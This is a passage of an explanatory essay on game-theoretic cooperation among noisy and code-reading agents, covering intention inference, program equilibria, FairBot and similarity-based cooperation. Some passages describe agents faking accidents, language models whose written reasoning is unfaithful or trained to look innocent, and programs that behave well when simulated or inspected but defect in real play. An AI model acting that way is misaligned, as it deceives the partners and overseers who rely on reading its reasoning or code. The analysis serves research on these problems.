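The participants in that experiment could see their partner's intentions on a screen, but software agents usually have to infer them. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built an agent that treats its partner's moves as noisy evidence of hidden intentions. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to infer what its partner intended and updates its counts of how those intentions seem to respond to each outcome. It uses these counts to estimate p in the formula above, and so learns how far to trust its partner. It chooses moves by active inference, a method from neuroscience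 that scores each move by both its expected payoff and what the agent will learn from it. They compared it with a "literal" agent that works in much the same way but assumes every move was intended.

Each game lasted 5,000 rounds, and the results average 30 runs with different random seeds. At ε = 0.05, two inferring agents cooperated more than two literal ones, but at 0.10 the two pairs were about level. Between 0.10 and 0.15, mutual cooperation between the inferring agents fell from 60% to 25% of rounds, and their score dropped below that of the literal pair, which declined only gradually. The next table shows a similar pattern in the shorter trial runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose each agent's settings.

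| Rounds of mutual cooperation | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inferring agents | 92% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 13% |
| Two literal agents | 92% | 64% | 57% | 46% | 33% |

Against tit-for-tat, the inferring agent did better than the literal one in the main runs and never collapsed. The advantage may be small, since their scores in the trial runs differed by no more than 0.01 points a round for ε up to 0.15. Against win-stay, lose-shift, both agents learned to exploit their opponent, the inferring agent slightly more slowly because it began by excusing more. Inference also made little difference in the Stag Hunt, where exploiting a cooperator scores lower than cooperating with it.

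To explain the collapse, Mahadew and Shock examined what the inferring agents had learned by round 500. The agents planned five rounds ahead, so the table covers five rounds, starting from one in which both agents meant to cooperate.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that the partner means to cooperate in the next round | 95% | 91% | 76% |
| The same for all of the next five rounds | 79% | 61% | 26% |
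| Defections in five rounds that the agent would blame on noise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a loyal partner stays within that limit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Chance that a hostile partner does | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Actual rate of mutual cooperation | 80% | 60% | 25% |

The agents could still tell noise from hostility at ε = 0.15, because a loyal partner would almost always stay within the limit of two defections and a hostile one would almost always exceed it. But they no longer expected cooperation to last. Each agent estimated about a one-in-four chance that its partner would intend to cooperate for five rounds in a row, so it treated hostility as the normal case and defected. Similarly, with the values in the first row, the single-round formula gives a 52% probability that a lone defection is an accident at the two lower error rates, but only 36% at the highest.

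Trust falls this far because each agent's doubts give the other good reason to doubt. Suppose an accident makes Alice suspicious enough to defect on purpose. Bob correctly infers that she meant it and retaliates, and Alice correctly infers that he meant it too. Both add these rounds to their counts, so each trusts the other less from then on. Tit-for-tat keeps no such expectations and cooperates whenever its partner cooperated in the previous round, which lets a partner that infers intentions regain its trust.

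The figures from round 500 can't prove this explanation, because low trust could be a result of the collapse as well as its cause. Two other results support it more directly. When Mahadew and Shock started the agents with beliefs that favoured reciprocity, mutual cooperation at ε = 0.15 was 71%, compared with 26% for neutral beliefs and 14% for beliefs that favoured defection. In the trial runs at ε = 0.05, pairs that updated their beliefs every 5 rounds cooperated in 16% of rounds, compared with 82% for pairs that updated every 50 rounds.

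Fixed forgiveness does about as well as neutral inference, or better. Two generous tit-for-tat players, using the largest safe q for each error rate, would average 2.84, 2.67 and 2.50 points a round at ε = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The inferring pair averaged 2.84, 2.69 and 2.11 with neutral starting beliefs. With starting beliefs that favoured reciprocity, it averaged 2.91, 2.87 and 2.81, but a designer can safely build in that much trust only if the agent's partners are likely to reciprocate.

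Mahadew and Shock also gave the true error rate to the inferring agent but not to the literal agent, so the comparison can't fully separate the value of representing intentions from the value of knowing the error rate. A wrong error rate would distort the agent's judgements. If Bob means to cooperate 99% of the time and 5% of his moves go wrong, each defection has an 84% chance of being an accident, but an agent that assumes a 1% error rate would put that chance at 50%. An agent can estimate the rate by comparing its own choices with its actual moves, as Hutter suggests, as long as it can see its own slips and its partner slips equally often.

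### Faking an accident

An agent that excuses accidents gives its partner a reason to fake them. A single fake may be impossible to detect, but a long record can show more defections than noise would explain. Hutter's forgiving version of tit-for-tat counts how often the partner has defected after the strategy itself cooperated. After the first few rounds, it always cooperates as long as this count is less than two standard deviations above the number expected from noise alone. At ε = 0.05, noise produces an average of 5 defections in 100 rounds, and the strategy tolerates 9. In 10,000 rounds, noise produces an average of 500, and the strategy tolerates 543. The allowance for extra defections shrinks from about 4% of rounds to 0.4%, so a cheat gains almost nothing per round in a very long game.

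Shorter games give a cheat more room. The table shows how long it takes before the record of an average cheat fails Hutter's test.

| Share of rounds in which the cheat chooses to defect | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 2,300 rounds | About 5,600 rounds |
| 5% | 94 rounds | 225 rounds |
| 10% | 23 rounds | 56 rounds |

In a match of 200 rounds with 10% noise, a cheat could typically make ten deliberate defections without failing the test, gaining 20 points while its partner lost 30. A stricter test would catch the cheat sooner but would also fail more honest partners. Even under Hutter's limit, an honest partner's record is too poor to pass after 100 rounds in about 3% of cases at ε = 0.05, and the strategy then returns to ordinary tit-for-tat until the record improves. Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't need to judge motive, because a player that has to make amends for every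 defection has little reason to disguise one as an accident.

Alice could also ask Bob what he meant to do, but his answer may be weak evidence. Au and Nau doubted that any communication protocol could reliably identify accidents among agents that don't fully trust one another. In an experiment by Arechar and colleagues, players could state their intentions, and each move had a 1/8 chance of going wrong. When a player's move came out as defection but the player claimed to have chosen cooperation, the claim was true 24% of the time if cooperation was worth twice its cost, and 8% of the time if it was worth 1.5 times its cost.

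Even so, the claims carried some information. Judging by how often participants chose to cooperate, a defection without any message would have been an accident only about 10% of the time at the higher benefit and 3% at the lower one. A claim of accident more than doubled those odds because participants admitted about 60% of their deliberate defections. They seem to have understood this to some degree. At the higher benefit, they forgave a claimed accident 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated in the round before, but only 16% if the partner had just made the same claim.

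Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a partner more to examine than a one-line claim. This text is good evidence of intention only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately shows how the model reached its decision. According to a prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), reasoning can fail this test by stating reasons that were not the real ones or by leaving out something that affected the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines reasoning that a model writes after it has committed to an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a gap between what reasoning models write while thinking and what their answers disclose. It cites earlier work showing that models' written reasoning doesn't always match their actual reasoning, but also a 2025 essay in which the research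 organisation METR argued that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful".

Both can be true, because evidence can be useful without being perfectly reliable. Suppose a defection is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and that the reasoning of a model that defects by accident always shows a plan to cooperate. If deliberate defectors' reasoning shows such a plan 40% of the time, about as often as people made the false claim, then finding the plan raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 71%. If their reasoning shows it only 5% of the time, the chance rises to 95%. A general measure of faithfulness doesn't measure this rate among deliberate defectors, since most questions put to a model give it no reason to hide a defection. The rate could also change once agents start reading each other's reasoning. If models earn more when their reasoning looks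 innocent, training them to earn more will favour innocent-looking reasoning, whatever they go on to do.

In the experiment with visible intentions, the computer recorded each choice before noise could change it, so participants didn't have to trust their partners' accounts. A platform that hosts software agents could similarly log every command separately from its result. From the log, an operator could tell whether an agent had issued the right command, but not whether it had deliberately sent the command through a server it expected to fail.

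## Cooperation that depends on reading the other's program

Agents that can read each other's code may not need a record of past behaviour, or a later round in which to punish defection, in order to cooperate. Game theorists study such agents in a program game. Alice and Bob each submit a program, each program receives the other's text as input, and the programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

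In an ordinary one-round game, Alice scores higher by defecting because Bob's move can't depend on hers. In a program game, Bob's program can detect that Alice's will defect and defect too, which leaves her with 1 point instead of 3. This deters defection only if Bob's program reads Alice's correctly. The three main designs read the other program in different ways, and misreading affects each of them differently.

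### Cooperating only with an identical program

The simplest design compares texts:

```
if the opponent's program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

According to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) first showed that this program allows cooperation, and Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later showed it again. Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in a 2004 paper. If both players submit the program, each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

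Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem. Programs that compare texts can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. These payoffs can be unequal. For example, Alice's program might cooperate 60% of the time if Bob's always cooperates, and always defect otherwise. Bob would earn an average of 1.8 and Alice 3.8, and Bob would still accept because refusing would earn him 1.

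This design is fragile because any difference between the programs' texts triggers defection. Two otherwise identical programs defect against each other if one has an extra space or a changed comment, or if one writes the same rule in another order, such as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". The players can avoid this by agreeing on an exact text in advance or by giving each program a list of acceptable variants. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that such a list fixes the set of cooperators in advance, so the program still can't work out whether a new partner deserves cooperation.

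Random reading errors do much less harm than lasting differences between the programs' texts. Suppose both players submit the same text, but each comparison independently fails 1% of the time. Each player then averages 2.99 points. If Alice's comparison fails, she defects while Bob cooperates, but the game ends there, so no retaliation follows. An extra space in one program, by contrast, lowers both scores to 1 every time the two programs play.

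Looser text matching can instead lead a program to cooperate with one that defects. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Simulating the opponent and copying its move

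A program can ignore the opponent's wording and run its code to see what it does. The obvious version cooperates if the simulated opponent cooperates and defects otherwise. But two such programs never finish, because Alice's simulates Bob's, which simulates Alice's, and so on, in the kind of loop that Danielson's programs could fall into. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the loop by adding a small chance of cooperating without looking:

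```
with probability g:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    simulate the opponent's program playing against this one
    copy the simulated move
```

Each program in the chain of simulations stops it with probability g, the grounding probability, so the chain eventually ends, after an average of (1 − g)/g simulations. The program at the end cooperates, and all the others copy that move back up the chain. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, but here the earlier "rounds" take place only inside the simulations.

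A high g ends the chain quickly but makes Alice's program cooperate more often with defectors. Suppose Bob's program cooperates with probability x. Alice's then cooperates with probability g + (1 − g)x, and Bob's expected payoff is highest at x = 1 only if g is at most 1/3. This is also the limit on q for generous tit-for-tat. At g = 0.4, Bob would do better with a program that defects about one time in six, which would earn him 3.02. For a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3, which matches the generosity formula.

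So far, each program has read its simulations correctly. Now suppose it misreads the simulated move with probability ε, perhaps because of a fault in the software that runs the simulation or records its result. The following formula and table are an extension of Oesterheld's model and do not come from his papers. If p is the chance that a program cooperates against a copy of itself, then

p = g + (1 − g)[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

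which gives

p = (g + (1 − g)ε)/(1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2ε)).

The table shows the results for ε = 0.01.

| g | Average number of simulations | Chance of cooperating with a copy | Each of two copies earns | A constant defector earns against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 2.36 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 | 2.92 | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 1.08 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.52 | 2.30 | 1.04 |

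A misreading anywhere in the chain reverses every move above it, until another misreading switches them back. With g = 0.01, a chain contains about one misreading on average, so the final move is not much better than a coin toss. As g approaches zero, the average payoff falls to 2.25, the same as the long-run score of two tit-for-tat players with noise.

With q in place of g, the formula gives the long-run cooperation rate of two generous tit-for-tat players who misread each other's moves at rate ε. Both q and g are the chance of cooperating regardless of what the opponent seems to have done. To keep cooperation at 90%, g must be about eight times ε when both are small. At ε = 5%, g must be 0.29, not far below the limit of 1/3.

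Time limits are another reason not to set g too low. If a platform stops any chain after 100 simulations and records a defection, the programs above copy it. This would happen in 37% of runs at g = 0.01, but in only about 0.003% at g = 0.1.

Running every simulation twice to catch misreadings would not help, because each program that didn't stop at once would start two more, and the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. If both players did this with g = 0.1, a program would have an 89% chance of never finishing. A better remedy is to shorten the chain. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that software could detect two programs of this type, identify that every step copies the one below, and infer that both will cooperate, without running the simulations. This would save time and remove the opportunities for misreading.

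Misreading also gives each player a reason to abandon the equilibrium. At g = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, Alice earns 2.92 if both players submit simulators. She would earn 2.97 by submitting a program that always cooperates, because Bob's program would then have only one simulation to misread instead of a chain of them. But if she did, Bob could switch to constant defection and earn 5. Programs that compare texts don't have this problem, because they defect against any replacement.

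### Searching for a proof

The last design reasons about the opponent's code without running it:

```
search all proofs of up to k characters for one showing
that the opponent cooperates with this program
if the search finds one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot and credit the idea to Vladimir Slepnev. Their version could search proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the design also works with a large enough limit on proof length.

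Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Most people expect them to defect, since each program seems to need the other to cooperate first, which would make both proof searches fail. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked, around 95% predicted defection.

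Two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the statement is "both programs cooperate". Their code shows that a proof of this statement would make it true, since each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. The theorem therefore applies, and the system can prove that both programs cooperate.

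The argument behind the theorem runs as follows:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence, Ψ, that means "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ itself, this yields a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
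4. That conclusion is exactly what Ψ means, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 implies that both programs cooperate.

The proof refers to itself once instead of simulating an endless chain of reasoning, so the searches don't have to loop forever. The two programs also don't have to be identical. FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or have different limits on proof length, as long as the limits are high enough.

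The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues also studied the opposite program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other when k is large, even though it looks more trusting than FairBot. The same theorem applies with the moves exchanged, so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that when the trusting program meets FairBot, the trusting program cooperates and FairBot defects. In their proof system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must be the one that defects.

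### What a failed search means

FairBot defects when its search for a proof of cooperation fails. This protects it from defectors, for which no valid proof exists. But the search can also fail against a program that would have cooperated, because the proof may be longer than k characters or the code may be too tangled to analyse. An unconditional cooperator whose code FairBot can't analyse gets 0, while FairBot gets 5. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot rewards only cooperation it can verify, which gives programmers a reason to write readable code.

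Some cooperative programs are hard to verify even though their code is short. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot the search fails, so the program cooperates. To verify this, FairBot must prove in at most k characters that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists, because the answer depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof a formal system needs to show that it contains no short contradictions. Both programs might cooperate, or FairBot might defect while the other program cooperates.

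Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second, but this works only if their designers have anticipated each other's code.

The effect of a random fault depends on whether it appears in the program's code. Suppose a hardware fault makes each FairBot miss its proof 1% of the time, and the code gives no sign of this. Each program still finds a proof about the other's code 99% of the time, and the average payoff is 2.99. But if Bob's code openly includes a 1% chance of failure, Alice's FairBot defects every time, because it can't prove that Bob's program will cooperate when sometimes it won't.

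FairBot could avoid this by accepting a proof that its opponent cooperates at least 95% of the time, but Bob could then deliberately defect in the other 5% of cases and earn 3.10. Critch and colleagues' probabilistic version removes this incentive by cooperating with probability q when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 98% for q = 0.99.

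Faults in the proof checker are more dangerous because they can make FairBot cooperate with a defector. If the checker wrongly accepts one invalid string in a billion, a search through ten billion strings will almost certainly find a false proof, whoever the opponent is. A program can guard against random faults by checking the proof again before acting on it, which adds very little work, unlike running a simulation twice. Repeated checks would not catch a flaw in the logic itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states in its derivation that the step from a proof of cooperation to actual cooperation assumes that the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

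### Which designs cooperate with each other

FairBot and the grounded simulator both cooperate with programs that always cooperate, although they could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds one proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and another that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails, which requires also assuming that FairBot's own system is free of contradictions.

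The table shows how each design treats four kinds of opponent when it makes no errors.

| Design | An exact copy | A reworded copy | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Grounded simulator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability g |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
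| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Oesterheld asked whether these designs cooperate with one another, since different teams may well choose different ones. He proved that the grounded simulator, FairBot and PrudentBot do, as does a variant of FairBot that looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Any two of these four form an equilibrium if g is within its limit. The program that compares texts is not compatible with any of them.

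Löb's theorem explains why FairBot and the simulator cooperate with each other. If FairBot had a proof that the simulator would cooperate, FairBot would cooperate, and the simulator would copy it. A proof of the simulator's cooperation would therefore imply that it cooperates, and the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The simulator cooperates with a constant defector with probability g, so PrudentBot must accept an opponent that defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − g instead of always.

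This compatibility is sensitive to noise. If the simulator misreads 1% of its simulations and g is 0.1, it cooperates with a steady cooperator 99.1% of the time. If FairBot takes these errors into account, it can't prove that the simulator will cooperate, so it defects. The simulator usually detects this and defects too, cooperating only 10.9% of the time. The same error rate would lower each one's score by less than a tenth of a point if two simulators played each other, but it ends mutual cooperation between the simulator and FairBot unless FairBot accepts proofs about probabilities.

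Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs would spread in a population. They took eight programs, including FairBot and constant defection, and let those with higher payoffs become more common. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation. FairBot sometimes took over completely, but more often it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a program modelled on tit-for-tat. The outcomes of two pairings depended on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation. The simulations did not include errors in reading programs.

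### More players and longer memories

The grounded simulator can look at only one move by one opponent. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the simulations would multiply just as they do when two players run each simulation twice. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a three-player example in which simulating one opponent at random doesn't solve the problem. Each player earns 6 if all cooperate. If player 2 defects, it earns 11, and the others can make this unprofitable only if player 1 takes points from it while player 3 also defects. Player 1's program might simulate player 3, get a defection as the result, and have no way to determine whether player 3 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 2.

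Their solution makes all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a long list of random numbers. If the first number is below g, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it removes one or more numbers from the front of the list and passes the rest to every program it simulates, including a copy of itself. They all reach the stopping number at the same point. By removing different amounts, a program can reconstruct a whole imaginary history of play, so it can use strategies such as permanent punishment or win-stay, lose-shift, which depend on more than the opponent's last move.

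If all the players use the same public list, they all simulate the same history. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for this case, showing that the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure with everyone else against it. Players who draw their own lists simulate different histories, which creates a problem similar to that of private observation. Player 1 may see a defection that calls for joint punishment while player 3 sees only cooperation. A player can therefore defect with a small probability and expect that the others will rarely both detect it.

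Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no program that relies only on simulation can achieve everything that comparing texts can. This limit does not apply to some games, including their three-player example, where each player's payoff is the sum of a separate contribution from each player's move. Exactly which equilibria are possible in general is still unknown.

Programs that share random numbers can also fail in new ways. If they use different values of g, they still stop, but they no longer simulate the same repeated game. A program can also make itself harder to predict by using private random numbers in addition to the shared ones, so Cooper and colleagues let the others detect and punish this. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that such a rule may punish players with innocent reasons for privacy, such as choosing a password.

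### When the program read is not the program that runs

Critch and colleagues proved that FairBot can never cooperate while its opponent defects. The proof assumes that each agent carries a valid copy of its own source code. That assumption fails if Bob's operator swaps his program after Alice's FairBot has read it, as in the earlier case of a model replaced after inspection. Alice's FairBot may then correctly prove that the old program cooperates and still end up cooperating with a defector, because a sound formal system rules out false conclusions about the program it was given but can't establish that Bob is still running it.

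Designs that compare program text or simulate the opponent are equally exposed, because the file they compare or run can be outdated. An opponent that can detect when it is being simulated can also cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues' programs prevent this by giving simulated programs the same kind of input as real ones. Duclaux and colleagues describe the corresponding problem with testing. If Alice knows only how Bob's program behaves on certain test inputs, he can change its behaviour on all other inputs without her noticing.

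They also proved a general limit on this kind of cooperation. If each player can always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player, the equilibria in which players don't randomise between programs lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Reading code therefore supports cooperation only to the extent that each player can detect changes in the other's behaviour from what it reads.

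Detection doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose Alice discovers a swap with probability d before she acts, and then defects. Bob's swap earns him 5 if she misses it and 1 if she doesn't, so he gains nothing as long as

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

This is the same threshold as for δ under permanent punishment. In both cases, a defector gains 2 points if it goes unpunished and loses 4 of its 5 points if it is punished.

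Checking for swaps can cause errors. Alice could compare a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, with the one she recorded on Monday. But any update changes the hash, even one that only fixes a spelling mistake in a comment. If she defects whenever the hash changes, her check has the same weakness as comparing texts. She can avoid this by rereading the program when the hash changes, as long as she has time and the operator can't make another change before the game starts. A referee who collects both programs and runs exactly those files would prevent swaps, and the formal model of a program game in effect assumes such a referee.

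Even a referee can't help if the submitted file leaves out what determines the program's behaviour. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a program that consists of a prompt for a language model. Another player may know the prompt but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Knowing the weights might not help much either. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output.

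## Partial knowledge of the other's program

Most agents can't read each other's code in full. Alice may know only which company built Bob's program, how it behaved on some tests, or how often its answers match her own. These clues are incomplete and sometimes wrong. In an early result from economics, slightly unreliable clues supported much less cooperation than perfect ones.

### A commitment seen through noise

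A submitted program is a commitment, because it fixes in advance how its owner will act. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a simpler commitment, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move imperfectly. In Bagwell's example, a leading firm chooses how much to produce, and a second firm responds. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give these payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair:

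| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader produces a normal amount** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns one point more from normal output than from high output, much as a defector does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the follower sees the leader's output before choosing, it produces little after high output and a normal amount after normal output. The leader then earns 2 by committing to high output and only 1 by producing the normal amount.

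Now suppose that the follower misreads the leader's output with probability ε. The argument that commitment becomes worthless has three premises:

1. Neither firm randomises, so in equilibrium the follower knows what the leader will do before any signal arrives.
2. Either signal can follow either output, however rarely.
3. The follower has a single best reply to each output, and the signal matters to it only as evidence of that output.

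Suppose the leader is expected to produce a lot, but the follower sees normal output. By the first two premises, the follower attributes the signal to an error, so it produces little, just as it would have if it had seen high output. The leader can foresee this, so it secretly produces the normal amount and earns 3 instead of 2. High output is therefore not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both firms produce the normal amount and the leader earns 1. An error rate of one in a million has the same effect as one in ten. Players with private signals have the same problem, because they too can attribute any evidence against someone they already trust to error.

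Van Damme and Hurkens rejected the first premise in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997). Suppose the error rate is 1% and the leader randomises, producing the normal amount 1% of the time. A signal of normal output is then equally likely to be true or false. The follower earns the same from either reply to that signal, so it can respond with normal output 51% of the time, which punishes the leader just enough to make it indifferent between its two outputs. The leader averages 1.99, compared with 2 from a perfectly visible commitment, and the average approaches 2 as errors become rarer.

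The two equilibria give very different predictions, and theory doesn't determine which one players will reach. Oechssler and Schlag examined several ways populations might adjust their strategies over time. Under a broad class of gradual adjustment processes, the equilibrium without commitment attracts nearby populations, and the range of starting points that lead to it does not shrink to zero as the noise does. Under the most common of these processes, populations near the mixed equilibrium circle it without settling. Populations reach the commitment outcome every time only when players always move towards an exact best reply to the current population.

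People did better than the argument predicts. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 students play a similar game for money, with a new partner in each of five rounds. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose to commit.

| Wrong signals | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

With noise, leaders committed more often as they gained experience. Huck and Müller thought some leaders in the game without noise became bored and tried something else. Most followers acted on their signals. In the last round with 10% noise, all seven followers whose signal showed no commitment responded accordingly, as did 12 of the 13 whose signal showed commitment. They had some reason to, because leaders' choices varied enough to make the signals informative.

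Making observation costly has a similar effect to making it noisy. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a small cost to see the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could not see the action at all. A follower that is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check. The same problem could affect agents that spend computing time reading one another's code. However, the paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

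In Bagwell's game, nobody sees how the follower uses its signals, so the follower loses nothing by ignoring them. But when two programs observe each other, Alice's program might detect that Bob's ignores its signals and defect in response.

### Cooperating with similar programs

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which two programs learn a single number about each other, a similarity signal that measures how different they are. Cooperating gives the other player G points, while defecting gives the defector 1 point. Each player therefore gets G if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets G + 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

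Each player submits a program with a threshold. Each program receives the difference between the two thresholds plus an independent random error. It cooperates if this noisy difference is no greater than its own threshold, and defects otherwise. Suppose the error is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, the true difference is 0, so the noisy difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

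The table shows what happens if Alice lowers her threshold while Bob's stays at 1.

| Alice's threshold | She cooperates | Bob cooperates | She earns if G = 3 | If G = 2 | If G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

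If Alice lowers her threshold by x, the gap grows by x, so Bob's program cooperates less often by x. Alice's program cooperates less often by 2x, because the difference it observes has grown and its threshold has fallen. She gains 2x points because her program defects more and loses Gx points because Bob's does too, so lowering her threshold doesn't benefit her as long as G ≥ 2. Raising it above Bob's doesn't benefit her either, since her program would cooperate as often as before and Bob's would cooperate less.

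Full cooperation is one of many equilibria. The players can also share any lower threshold above 0, in which case each cooperates with a probability equal to that threshold. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium too. The size of the errors makes no difference. If they ranged from 0 to 10, thresholds ten times as high would produce the same results.

The shape of the errors does matter. Suppose that G is exactly 2 and that errors cluster symmetrically around a single peak, like a bell curve. Both players use a threshold θ, and Alice considers lowering hers by x. Bob's program then switches to defection for errors between θ − x and θ. Alice's switches for errors anywhere between θ − 2x and θ, a range twice as wide. She gains 1 point for each time her program switches and loses 2 for each time Bob's does. Lowering her threshold therefore pays if

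P(θ − 2x < error < θ − x) > P(θ − x < error < θ).

If θ is above the peak, this is true for a small enough x, because errors become more common towards the peak. It is never true if θ is at or below the peak. The highest threshold the players can sustain is therefore the peak. Half of all errors fall below a symmetric peak, so each player cooperates at most half the time and earns 1.5 instead of 2.

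Smaller errors don't raise this limit, because they only move the thresholds closer together on the same scale. But without any errors, two programs with a threshold of 0 would always cooperate. The average score of two tit-for-tat players jumps in the same way between no noise and very little noise, though for a different reason.

Players can cooperate more often when the reward is higher. Extending the calculation to normally distributed errors gives cooperation rates of up to about 90% at G = 2.5 and 96% at G = 3. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that players can never cooperate fully if errors have no upper bound. When the threshold is high enough to excuse almost every error, few errors fall near it, so a slightly more selfish partner hardly changes how often the program defects. If errors do have an upper limit, the program can set its threshold there and excuse every honest error while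 still reacting to any added difference.

Full cooperation also depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players can't sustain it even when errors are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Alice could lower her threshold from 1 to 0.75 and earn 3.125 instead of 3, because defecting against a cooperator now gains 2 points instead of 1. The same method shows that the players can sustain cooperation at most two thirds of the time.

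Oesterheld and colleagues also considered players who try to fake similarity. Suppose G = 3, errors are evenly spread, and each player can make its program appear identical to the other's with probability m. A player that always defects earns 1 + 3m, compared with 3 from cooperation, so cooperation fails once more than two thirds of the fakes succeed.

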